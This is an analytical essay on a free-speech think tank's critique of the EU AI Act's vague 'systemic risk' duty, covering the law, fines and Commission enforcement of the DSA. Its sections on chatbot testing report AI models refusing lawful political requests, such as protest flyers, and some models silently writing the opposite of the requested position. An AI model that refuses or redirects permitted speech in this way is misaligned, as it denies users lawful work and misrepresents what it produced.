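# The Future of Free Speech on the EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose AI

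## The group, and the EU rules it criticises

The Future of Free Speech is a think tank at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee, that does research and advocacy on freedom of expression. Since 2024 it has criticised the duty that the European Union's AI Act places on companies behind the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The group thinks this duty is worded so loosely that a cautious company may make its chatbot refuse or water down lawful speech to avoid trouble with the regulator.

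Jacob Mchangama founded the group and runs it as executive director. He is also a research professor at Vanderbilt and a senior fellow at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech organisation. Most of the writing on the AI Act comes from Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a senior research fellow at the group. For funding its main report on AI, The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, the group thanks the Rising Tide Foundation and the Swedish Postcode Lottery Foundation, along with Vanderbilt for its support. Its main texts on the subject are these:

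- May 2024: Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, set out the worry about systemic risk days after EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. Joan Barata is a human rights lawyer and a former senior fellow of the group.
- April 2025: Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and their colleague Isabelle Anzabi published *One Year Later*, an update of the group's February 2024 test of how chatbots handle controversial questions.
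- October 2025: Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) brought out the first edition of *That Violates My Policies*, which compares AI and speech law in six jurisdictions and tests eight chatbots.
- 2026: the group published a second edition, with a new EU chapter by Calvet-Bademunt.

### Two tiers of duties

Most of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks. The chapter's duties apply to the provider, the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever that provider is based.

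The lower tier covers every provider. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the regulator on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to meet their own legal obligations. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model is in the upper tier. The lower-tier duties are mostly paperwork, and the group's complaint about systemic risk is not about them.

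Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models "with systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The free-speech argument is based on the duty to "assess and mitigate" risks, because an obvious way to mitigate a chatbot's risks is to stop it from giving certain kinds of answers.

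A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to measure directly, so Article 51 supplies a shortcut. The law presumes such capabilities once the training run has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is ten million billion billion of them. Engineers usually estimate the total like this:

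training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. A provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. In May 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata reported that commentators placed GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini above the threshold. The leading models of 2026 are almost certainly all above it, so the duty now applies to the model families behind the chatbots most people use.

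Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because the models harm, or could foreseeably harm, fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the many products that other firms build on it.

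The conditions about capabilities and scale narrow the definition of systemic risk, so one offensive answer to one user does not qualify. The definition is still broad because of the interests it lists, especially "society as a whole", which Calvet-Bademunt and Barata singled out as particularly vague. But the list also covers fundamental rights, which include freedom of expression, so on paper a model that suppressed lawful speech on a large scale could itself pose a systemic risk.

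### Fines, dates and the 2026 amendments

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, that is €3 billion. The maximum of 7% of turnover often given in summaries of the Act, such as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), applies to practices the Act bans. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market.

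The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties on model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. Nobody could enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers, including the power to fine, took effect. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes Brussels as the world's top AI regulator from that date. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

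An amending law took effect six days before the enforcement powers began, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, to August 2028. It does not change the definition of systemic risk, the compute threshold, the duties in either tier, the fines for model providers or the dates on which these apply.

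The omnibus expanded the AI Office's responsibilities. The Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is the finished product a person uses. National authorities supervise many AI systems. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises a system if the same corporate group makes both it and the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Office also has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines.

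Those services are already subject to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, which requires the largest of them to assess and mitigate their own systemic risks. The Commission enforces that duty too, and the omnibus makes the DSA risk assessment the starting point for AI inside such a service.

### What the Code of Practice is in law

The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns the general duties of Articles 53 and 55 into concrete steps. Signing is voluntary, but providers that sign may rely on the code to show compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard for general-purpose AI models. Other providers must show the Commission that they have another adequate way of complying.

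A company that meets a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must start by assuming that it also meets the law. Signatories to a code of practice get no such presumption. The European Parliament and Council made this explicit in the omnibus, writing that codes have "limited legal effect", but added that providers should be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU.

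A provider that follows the Code is still in a fairly strong position. The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, and punishing a company for doing what an "adequate" code describes would look odd. But the Code cannot narrow Article 3(65), because the Act remains the binding text and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what it means.

### The test for restrictions on speech

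The group judges these rules by the three-part test of European human rights law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. For someone asking a chatbot questions, the right to receive information matters as much as the right to impart it. A state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction meets all three parts of the test.

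1. The restriction must be "prescribed by law". Since *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights has taken this to mean a rule that people can find and that is precise enough for them to foresee, to a reasonable degree, the consequences of their actions.
2. It must serve a legitimate aim from the list in Article 10, which includes national security, public safety, the prevention of crime, the protection of health and the rights of others.
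3. It must be "necessary in a democratic society". There has to be a pressing social need, and the restriction has to be proportionate to it.

The EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression in nearly the same way as the Convention. Article 11 grants the freedom in similar words. Under Article 52, any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve either an objective of general interest or the need to protect other people's rights. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, it has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect more.

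From 2 December 2026, the omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council concede that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and justify them in the terms of the Charter. The image ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and it requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from providers of ordinary image generators. One can dispute the details, but a provider can tell fairly well what content the ban covers, whereas Article 3(65) names interests to protect but no type of content.

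The test binds governments and EU institutions, but not companies such as OpenAI or Mistral directly. A chatbot's refusal to discuss a topic does not by itself breach the Convention, though the test can apply to a law that pushes the company into refusing. The boundary is slightly unclear because the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, says in a guidance note on generative AI that states must sometimes actively protect expression, even between private parties. The group goes further and holds companies to the same standard as a matter of good practice. In a conference paper that The Future of Free Speech lists among its publications, Calvet-Bademunt argues that providers should align their usage policies (their published rules on what users may ask a model to do) with international human rights law.

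### The group's overall verdict

Someone who read only the group's articles on systemic risk might expect it to place the EU near the bottom of any league table. In the October 2025 report, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues put it second of six:

| Rank | Jurisdiction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 93.8% |
| 2 | European Union | 91.3% |
| 3 | Brazil | 85.8% |
| 4 | South Korea | 70.0% |
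| 5 | India | 58.5% |
| 6 | China | 12.0% |

Besides the AI Act, the scores cover defamation, hate speech, explicit content, elections and copyright, plus measures that help people express themselves, such as AI literacy programmes. They are also the group's own judgements, and its staff wrote the EU and US chapters while outside experts wrote the other four. The 2.5-point gap between the United States and the EU should therefore not carry much weight, though the gap between either of them and China should carry more. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues wrote that the EU "performed strongly" thanks to the Convention and the Charter, but they were concerned about its broad hate speech rules and "poorly defined" systemic-risk provisions.

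The 2026 chapter seems less positive. Its abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Calvet-Bademunt on AI and Free Expression in the EU* (2026), calls the findings "a mixed picture". Calvet-Bademunt again credits the EU with strong written protections, and he approves of some of the AI Act's rules, including the ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images. But he writes that Europe has been too quick to justify restrictions on contentious speech and that courts have often failed to correct this, especially online. He also objects to open-ended provisions that mix concrete risks with loosely defined worries about disinformation and abstract harms to society, and he predicts misguided enforcement, legal uncertainty and self-censorship as a result. The abstract does not name Article 3(65), but the description of these provisions fits it well.

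This may not be a change of mind, since the ranking compares the EU with India and China, while the chapter measures it against its own Charter. Calvet-Bademunt thinks the Charter and the Convention already contain the remedy, if the authorities apply them seriously: restrictions must be precise, legitimate in their aim, necessary and proportionate, and lawmakers should adopt them only after considering less restrictive alternatives. He does not conclude that the EU should leave AI unregulated.

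## Does a vague duty push providers to restrict lawful speech?

The group made its core case in November 2024, shortly before the first draft of the Code of Practice came out. Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era*, does not number his premises, but the argument comes down to this:

1. Nobody can say with confidence what counts as a negative effect on "society as a whole".
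2. A provider risks a fine and bad publicity if it does too little about such effects, but no fine if it restricts too much.
3. Providers will therefore restrict content that is lawful but disputed.

Calvet-Bademunt draws on Daphne Keller, a scholar of platform law at Stanford, for the claim about incentives, and quotes her view that the compliance model "is a mismatch with the regulation of speech". Under this model, a company assesses its own risks, takes measures against them and shows the regulator its records. Those records will be full of content the company acted against, but nobody asks it to list the lawful content it wrongly blocked.

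In *Regulating platform risk and design*, Keller writes that lawmakers want to get rid of "lawful but awful" speech but often cannot ban it, so they tell platforms to improve their "systems" or "risk mitigation" instead. To see how a company might read such a rule, she asked a version of ChatGPT customised for platform regulation how to reduce risks to civic discourse and public security under the DSA. Its advice was to act against "harmful" content, a term that includes lawful speech in EU debates, and to monitor users proactively, although EU law forbids general monitoring requirements.

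A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of what a law means, and this one also omitted that the duties apply only to services with more than 45 million EU users. Keller argues that the answers were plausible, so a human reader could easily make the same mistake. She was writing about the DSA and American laws, not the AI Act, and she accepts that some rules on risk and design, such as those on privacy, need not affect speech.

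### A protest flyer under Article 3(65)

Calvet-Bademunt asks whether content would be a systemic risk if it promoted a protest, criticised the government, took a side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict or opposed abortion. He leaves the questions open, apparently expecting readers to think the answer might be yes. But he quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk only from "having a significant impact" onwards. He omits the opening condition that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which matters a great deal for his examples.

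Take someone who asks a chatbot for a flyer calling people to a march against a pension reform. To count as a systemic risk under Article 3, the flyer has to meet every part of the definition:

- **It must be a risk.** In the Act, "risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity. A peaceful march is not a harm, so one would have to point to something further, such as violence on the day, and estimate how likely the flyer makes it.
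- **The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities**, those of the most advanced models. A small, free model can write a decent flyer, and so can the organiser. The flyer fails here.
- **It must have a significant impact on the EU market**, through the models' reach or through negative effects on the listed interests. One flyer has no such impact. If a chatbot writes flyers for a million people, the answer depends on whom one asks. A minister might call a month of marches a threat to public security, while the marchers would call it democracy. The definition doesn't settle who is right, and it doesn't require the content to be illegal.
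- **It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain.** If a model is willing to write flyers, so are many of the products that other firms build on it. Almost any habit of a model would meet this condition.

So the flyer is not a systemic risk, and neither is an essay against abortion, a post about Gaza or a poem mocking a prime minister, because none of them needs an advanced model. An operation in which AI agents pose as thousands of citizens and argue with individual voters for weeks would probably be a systemic risk, because weaker models could not sustain it.

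The group's worry still applies under this reading, but in a narrower form. The definition limits which risks a provider must address, but Article 55 does not require the provider to choose the narrowest remedy. A provider worried about fake citizens could train its model to refuse all political persuasion, including the pension flyer. This argument is stronger than Calvet-Bademunt's because it holds even if everyone reads the definition strictly.

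The European Commission writes in its questions and answers on general-purpose AI models that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. If that is right, the condition about capabilities may exclude less than its wording suggests.

Recital 110 in the Act's preamble strengthens the worry about lawful speech. Its examples of systemic risk include negative effects on democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Since "illegal" is a separate item, the false content can presumably be lawful. Yet Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues point out that human rights law does not allow a state to ban information simply because it is false. An article that accuses a minister of corruption a week before an election, and gets some facts wrong, comes close to matching the recital's examples.

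A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty of its own, so the article would still have to meet the conditions in Article 3(65). Much of Recital 110 concerns quite different dangers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or escape human control. The recital as a whole makes the core of "systemic risk" fairly clear but leaves its limits hazy, and the speech that worries The Future of Free Speech falls near those limits.

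Calvet-Bademunt also complains that the definition does not mention freedom of expression, whereas the DSA does. Even if "fundamental rights" already cover it, the term gives providers little guidance. They still have to weigh expression against public security without any order of priority between them, and both sides of the abortion debate appeal to fundamental rights.

The condition about capabilities is also a problem for this reply, because refusing a request takes no advanced capability. Even a crude keyword filter can do it. If the flyer falls outside the definition because a weak model could write it, needless refusals should fall outside it for the same reason. On a looser reading, both may fall inside. It is hard to find a reading on which the flyer falls outside the definition but the law still punishes the provider for refusing to write it.

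Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, has criticised the definition on grounds that have little to do with free speech. In finance, "systemic risk" has long referred to cascading failures, in which one institution's collapse brings down others. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act stretches the term to cover harms that arise from the interaction between models and society, such as the erosion of democratic processes, and that these harms are speculative and hard to measure. He cites a taxonomy of such risks with thirteen main entries and fifty contributing factors. In his view, lawmakers wrote their uncertainty about AI into the law instead of resolving it, creating a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" that providers largely have to define for themselves. He still thinks regulation of general-purpose AI is essential.

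Carey's article is good evidence that the term has no settled meaning, but it does not show that companies will err on the side of restriction. If providers decide what the category contains, they could limit it to bioweapons and cyberattacks and leave out politics, which would also be less work. Whether they tend to restrict too much or too little depends on the consequences they face for each mistake.

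### What a fine costs and what a refusal costs

Suppose a provider earns its entire worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year from about 83 million subscribers, who each pay €240. These numbers are invented, but not absurd for a large AI company. The maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million, which is what 2.5 million subscribers pay in a year. One needless refusal costs the provider almost nothing. On this comparison alone, the provider should refuse anything that looks remotely risky.

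But the maximum fine is the wrong number to look at. What matters is how much the refusals reduce the chance of getting one. Restricting political content pays off only if:

drop in the yearly chance of a fine × size of the fine > subscribers lost × €240

Suppose that refusing all political persuasion lowers a provider's yearly chance of a maximum fine from 2% to 1%. That saves the provider €6 million a year on average, which is what 25,000 subscribers pay. If the refusals drive away more than 25,000 people, or 0.03% of subscribers, the provider loses money. Even if the refusals cut the chance of a fine by ten percentage points, the break-even point is only 250,000 people, or 0.3%. A chatbot that lectures its users could plausibly lose that many to a competitor.

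A provider that weighed possible fines against lost subscribers might well decide not to restrict much, even if the law is as vague as the group says. But companies may not reason this way, because a fine is conspicuous, while nobody can tell how many subscribers left because of refusals. An order to take the model off the EU market could also cost far more than the fine. And users who dislike a provider's caution need a less cautious one to switch to, but all the leading providers are under the same duty. The group is probably right that providers have an incentive to restrict too much, but the risk of losing customers makes that incentive weaker than its argument suggests.

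The procedure for fines slightly further weakens the incentive to restrict lawful speech. Under Article 101, the Commission has to establish intent or negligence, share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's side. The fine has to be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission would struggle to show negligence if a provider had written down why it lets its model argue both sides of the abortion debate. The provider would still have to pay its lawyers, and Article 101 offers no comparable protection to a user whose lawful request the model refused.

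In at least one case, a legal threat seems to have led to a crude filter. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT made false statements about him. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues recount that ChatGPT later broke off conversations in which his name came up, and that experts suspected OpenAI had hard-coded the block. Such a block also stops people from asking lawful questions about him or anyone else called Brian Hood. The group predicts this kind of reaction, but the threat here was specific. OpenAI knew who was complaining and about what, and it could resolve the problem by blocking his name.

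### What chatbots refuse

The group first tested chatbots in February 2024, when it reviewed the usage policies of six chatbots and asked them to write about disputed topics. Most of them significantly restricted what they would write and refused more than 40% of the prompts, according to an excerpt from the report in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. They would often argue one side of a question but not the other, though the report described its evidence for this as "anecdotal". In Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (2024), Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt linked the refusals to sweeping usage policies, such as Google's ban on "content that promotes or encourages hatred".

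At that point the AI Act was not yet in force, and its duties for model providers were about eighteen months away. Companies were already over-restricting, presumably because they feared embarrassment more than they feared regulators. This fits the group's picture of providers as cautious, but because refusals were common before the Act, a refusal today is not evidence that the Act caused it.

The April 2025 update found that some models had become more open. For the October 2025 report, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger test between 26 August and 10 September of that year, a few weeks after the duties had begun to apply. They gave eight models the same 64 prompts, 512 in total, on subjects such as reparations for racism, transgender athletes, the origin of COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. In 24 of the prompts they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 for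 a Facebook post promoting one. An answer that contradicted the request counted as a refusal, but one that did the job and added counterarguments did not. These are the shares of prompts that each model accepted:

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | All prompts, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not compared |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not compared |
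| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | not compared |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | not compared |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | not compared |

Refusals fell between the two tests at all three companies for which the group gives both figures: from 64% to 27% at Anthropic, from 54% to 9% at Google and from 29% to 20% at OpenAI. Mistral, the only EU company in the test, accepted nearly every request. Refusals should have risen if the approaching duties had made providers more cautious, so the group's own data count against its prediction, at least for this period.

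The drop in refusals is only weak evidence against the claim that a vague duty pushes providers to restrict lawful speech. The later test had more prompts, each model got each prompt only once, and all the prompts were in English. The Commission could not fine anyone until a year later. Other pressures, including the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", were pushing the companies towards openness. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that refusals would have fallen further without the AI Act.

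Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, acknowledge that refusals have declined but object that models still block lawful requests on abortion, Taiwan's sovereignty and the legacy of colonialism. They also note that usage policies are as vague and broad as ever. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that a vague legal duty leads to refusals. Google and Anthropic kept vague rules and refused far less, so vague rules alone don't lead to refusals. However, these were the companies' own rules, which they could apply as loosely as they liked.

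Only the two Chinese models refused plain requests for arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs. So state rules can clearly change what a chatbot will write. But the Chinese authorities are quite specific about what they don't want to see, and companies have no doubt that they are serious.

Models can also over-restrict speech without refusing outright. In a companion chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University took questions from news headlines and asked models to write social media posts answering yes or no. The models never refused. But when asked for a post answering no, the GPT and DeepSeek models wrote one answering yes 22% of the time. When asked for a yes, GPT wrote a no 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. A company that wanted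 to stay out of trouble without annoying its users might prefer such redirection to refusal, and users may not notice that it is a policy.

The largest of these tests comes from the Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions on content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and is funded through a trust financed by Meta. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, researchers collected 13,524 responses from ten models from six providers in March 2026. They asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second.

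Refusal rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, while GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both groups of countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the freer countries and 59% for the others. It always wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but never wrote one against Xi Jinping, sometimes saying that it does not write such material about any political leader. Most models refused flyers more often than poems. Calvet-Bademunt's example of content promoting a protest was therefore a good choice, because some models do refuse to write such content, whatever the reason.

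The reason for the refusals is unclear. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where no law forbids a flyer against the King of Thailand, so no law that applied to the user required a refusal. The Oversight Board suggests that biases in the training data, the companies' safety training and deliberate restrictions could all play a part. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor writes that poor due diligence could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that a separate study in *Nature* found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots' output. Differences in local law also don't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech well, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, which looks more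 like general caution about China than compliance with any statute.

The Board's findings are at most suggestive about the AI Act. They make it more believable that a law can affect what chatbots write for people far outside its territory, perhaps without anyone at the company deciding that it should. But none of the ten countries was in the EU, and neither the Board nor the group compared a model's answers to users inside the EU with its answers to users elsewhere. Both also finished testing before the Commission could fine anyone.

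## Can the Commission be trusted to enforce the duty neutrally?

The group's second objection is to the enforcer. Even a vague rule may do little damage if an independent body applies it with restraint, but the European Commission is a political institution. Calvet-Bademunt accepts that competent technical teams do the daily work, but they answer to a commissioner, and commissioners usually come from politics. Henna Virkkunen, who now oversees digital policy, used to be a minister in Finland.

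While the EU was debating the DSA, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression warned that the law's effect on human rights would depend on how narrowly lawmakers drafted the risk duties and how independent the regulators were. Calvet-Bademunt thinks the DSA's first months confirmed the warning.

### One department for two laws

The AI Office is part of DG Connect, the Commission department that also enforces the DSA. When Calvet-Bademunt and Barata pointed this out in May 2024, the department worked under Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister who was then commissioner for the internal market. The duties it enforces under the two laws are similar but not identical:

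| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly EU users | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Meaning of "systemic risk" | No definition, only a list of risks | The definition in Article 3(65) |
| Freedom of expression | Named explicitly | Covered only as one of the "fundamental rights" |
| Standard for mitigation | Reasonable, proportionate and effective | None in Article 55 beyond "assess and mitigate" |
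| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The DSA's list has four parts. CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute, summarises them as illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and a group that includes gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. CMPF describes the AI Act's definition as precise and technical by comparison, and the condition about advanced capabilities makes it narrower in one respect. But if a commissioner could misuse the DSA even though it asks for proportionate measures, the AI Act's sparser wording is a reason for concern.

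The two laws overlap when a company builds a model into a very large platform, as happened with the chatbot Grok on X. X then has to assess Grok's risks under the DSA. If it does so properly, regulators should presume under Recital 118 of the AI Act that the model also meets the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Help with building a biological weapon might be such a risk. The DSA does cover political posts, because its list of systemic risks includes effects on civic discourse and elections.

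Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) argues that the DSA misses harm from private conversations with chatbots, because most chatbots are not part of a platform. But on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU (PPC Land, 2026). According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, it is the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission's assessment focused on ChatGPT's search feature, so it is less clear how far the DSA covers ordinary conversations. Still, the DSA is now one of the laws that apply to political answers from Grok and at least part of ChatGPT, so the Commission's record of enforcing it is directly relevant.

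### Four interventions by Thierry Breton

Calvet-Bademunt's evidence for misuse of the DSA consists of four episodes between July 2023 and August 2024, all centred on Breton.

The first followed the riots that broke out in France after police fatally shot a teenager on 27 June 2023. Breton told France Info radio on 10 July that social media "didn't do enough", as The Star's *Social media 'didn't do enough' on moderation during French riots, Breton says* (2023) reported. *Platform shutdowns* (Körner, 2023), a written question from a member of the European Parliament, quotes him as saying that platforms would have to immediately delete hateful content and calls for revolt or killing, and that if they did not, "we" could fine them and "prohibit them from operating in our territory".

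Sixty-six civil society organisations asked him to explain. In his reply of 27 July, which appears in Access Now's *The EU must hold VLOPs accountable* (2023; VLOPs are very large online platforms), he described suspension as a temporary last resort and said that the Commission can only ask national regulators to go to a judge, who then decides. So on the radio he had claimed a power that the Commission does not have. Access Now (2023) answered on behalf of the signatories that the reply dealt with most of their concerns. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms did not apply until late August, so the remarks had no immediate legal effect, but the platforms still learned from them what the man in charge of enforcement wanted.

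In October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel, Breton wrote to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube. In his letter to Elon Musk, the owner of X, Breton (2023) complained that people were using the platform to spread "illegal content and disinformation". Reuters noted that he gave no details of the disinformation (Cyprus Mail, 2023). A week later, 28 organisations objected in ARTICLE 19's *Civil society open letter to Commissioner Breton* (2023) that disinformation is not automatically illegal, that the DSA contains no basis for his demand for an answer within 24 hours, and that, contrary to his claim, it does not oblige platforms to "consistently and diligently" enforce their own policies.

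The Future of Free Speech also signed that letter, so it is not independent support for the group's account. But Breton's own words confirm the letter's complaint about illegal content and disinformation. Calvet-Bademunt leaves out that the signatories also wanted robust enforcement and considered questions about disinformation to be within the DSA team's mandate. They objected to how Breton read the law.

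The point about company policies may matter most for chatbots. Google and Anthropic can apply their vague usage policies loosely. If a commissioner told them to enforce every word, a ban on content that "promotes hatred" could become a state restriction that no lawmaker voted for.

The third episode is harder to verify. In February 2024 Politico, relying on four anonymous officials, reported that Breton had wanted DSA investigations into X's handling of the Israel-Hamas conflict and got them within weeks. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata quote the report, and Calvet-Bademunt rightly uses the word "allegedly". The timing is consistent with the report, since Foo and Dang (2023), in *EU investigates X for DSA compliance*, reported a first investigation of X on 13 October, three days after the letter to Musk. But the timing does not show that the technical staff disagreed or that the evidence was thin,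 and a commissioner may reasonably want an investigation into something in his own portfolio.

Breton's last and clumsiest intervention came on 12 August 2024, when he warned Musk, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, to take measures against the amplification of harmful content. Euronews (2024) summarised his reasoning as being that the interview would take place outside the EU but could affect public order inside it. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), Breton also reminded Musk of the open proceedings against X and referred to illegal content, which is a narrower category than "harmful" content. But he gave the warning before anyone had said anything, while his department was investigating X, and that is close to what the group fears. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt later described the warning as a threat to Musk "for interviewing Trump", which goes slightly too far, since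 Breton did not object to the interview as such.

The next day, the Commission said that Breton had not agreed the timing or wording of his letter with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, according to a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *EU commissioner sent letter to Musk about Trump interview without permission*. Breton resigned in September. ABC News' *A French member of the European Commission resigns* describes a dispute over whether France should nominate him for another term, and calls von der Leyen's possible motives unclear. He had irritated colleagues by acting alone, as he did with the letter, but nothing shows that he lost his job because of it.

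The disavowal helps the Commission's case only a little, because a company that receives such a letter cannot know whether the other commissioners agree with it and may change its moderation before anyone disavows the letter. Still, all four episodes concern one unusually combative commissioner. In November 2025, more than a year after he left, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt still cited the riots, the Gaza letters and the Trump interview as early warning signs from the DSA.

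### What the Commission has punished

Formal decisions under the DSA look quite different from Breton's letters. The first fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, came out of proceedings that the Commission had opened two years earlier, in the months after the Gaza letters. Even if Breton did push for a case about the war, this part of it ended in a fine for breaches of transparency duties (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Users could mistake X's paid blue checkmarks for proof of identity, and researchers could not properly examine its advertising.

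The Commission has fined two online marketplaces far more than it fined X. It fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). Temu's €200 million fine also concerned illegal goods, and the company has since promised a proper risk analysis (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the Commission provisionally found Meta in breach of the DSA over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). None of these cases punishes a political opinion. Both marketplaces are Chinese, and their larger fines also count against the idea that the Commission uses the DSA mainly to go after Musk.

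A case against TikTok comes closer to lawful speech. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published in November 2026, the European Commission objects that the app keeps showing people more of what they watch, even if that is video after video about sadness, isolation or body image. Such videos are usually legal, and the Commission objects to the endless repetition rather than to any single video. But TikTok can hardly reduce the repetition without deciding which videos are about sadness, and a teenager who posts about her depression could then reach fewer people. TikTok can still contest the finding.

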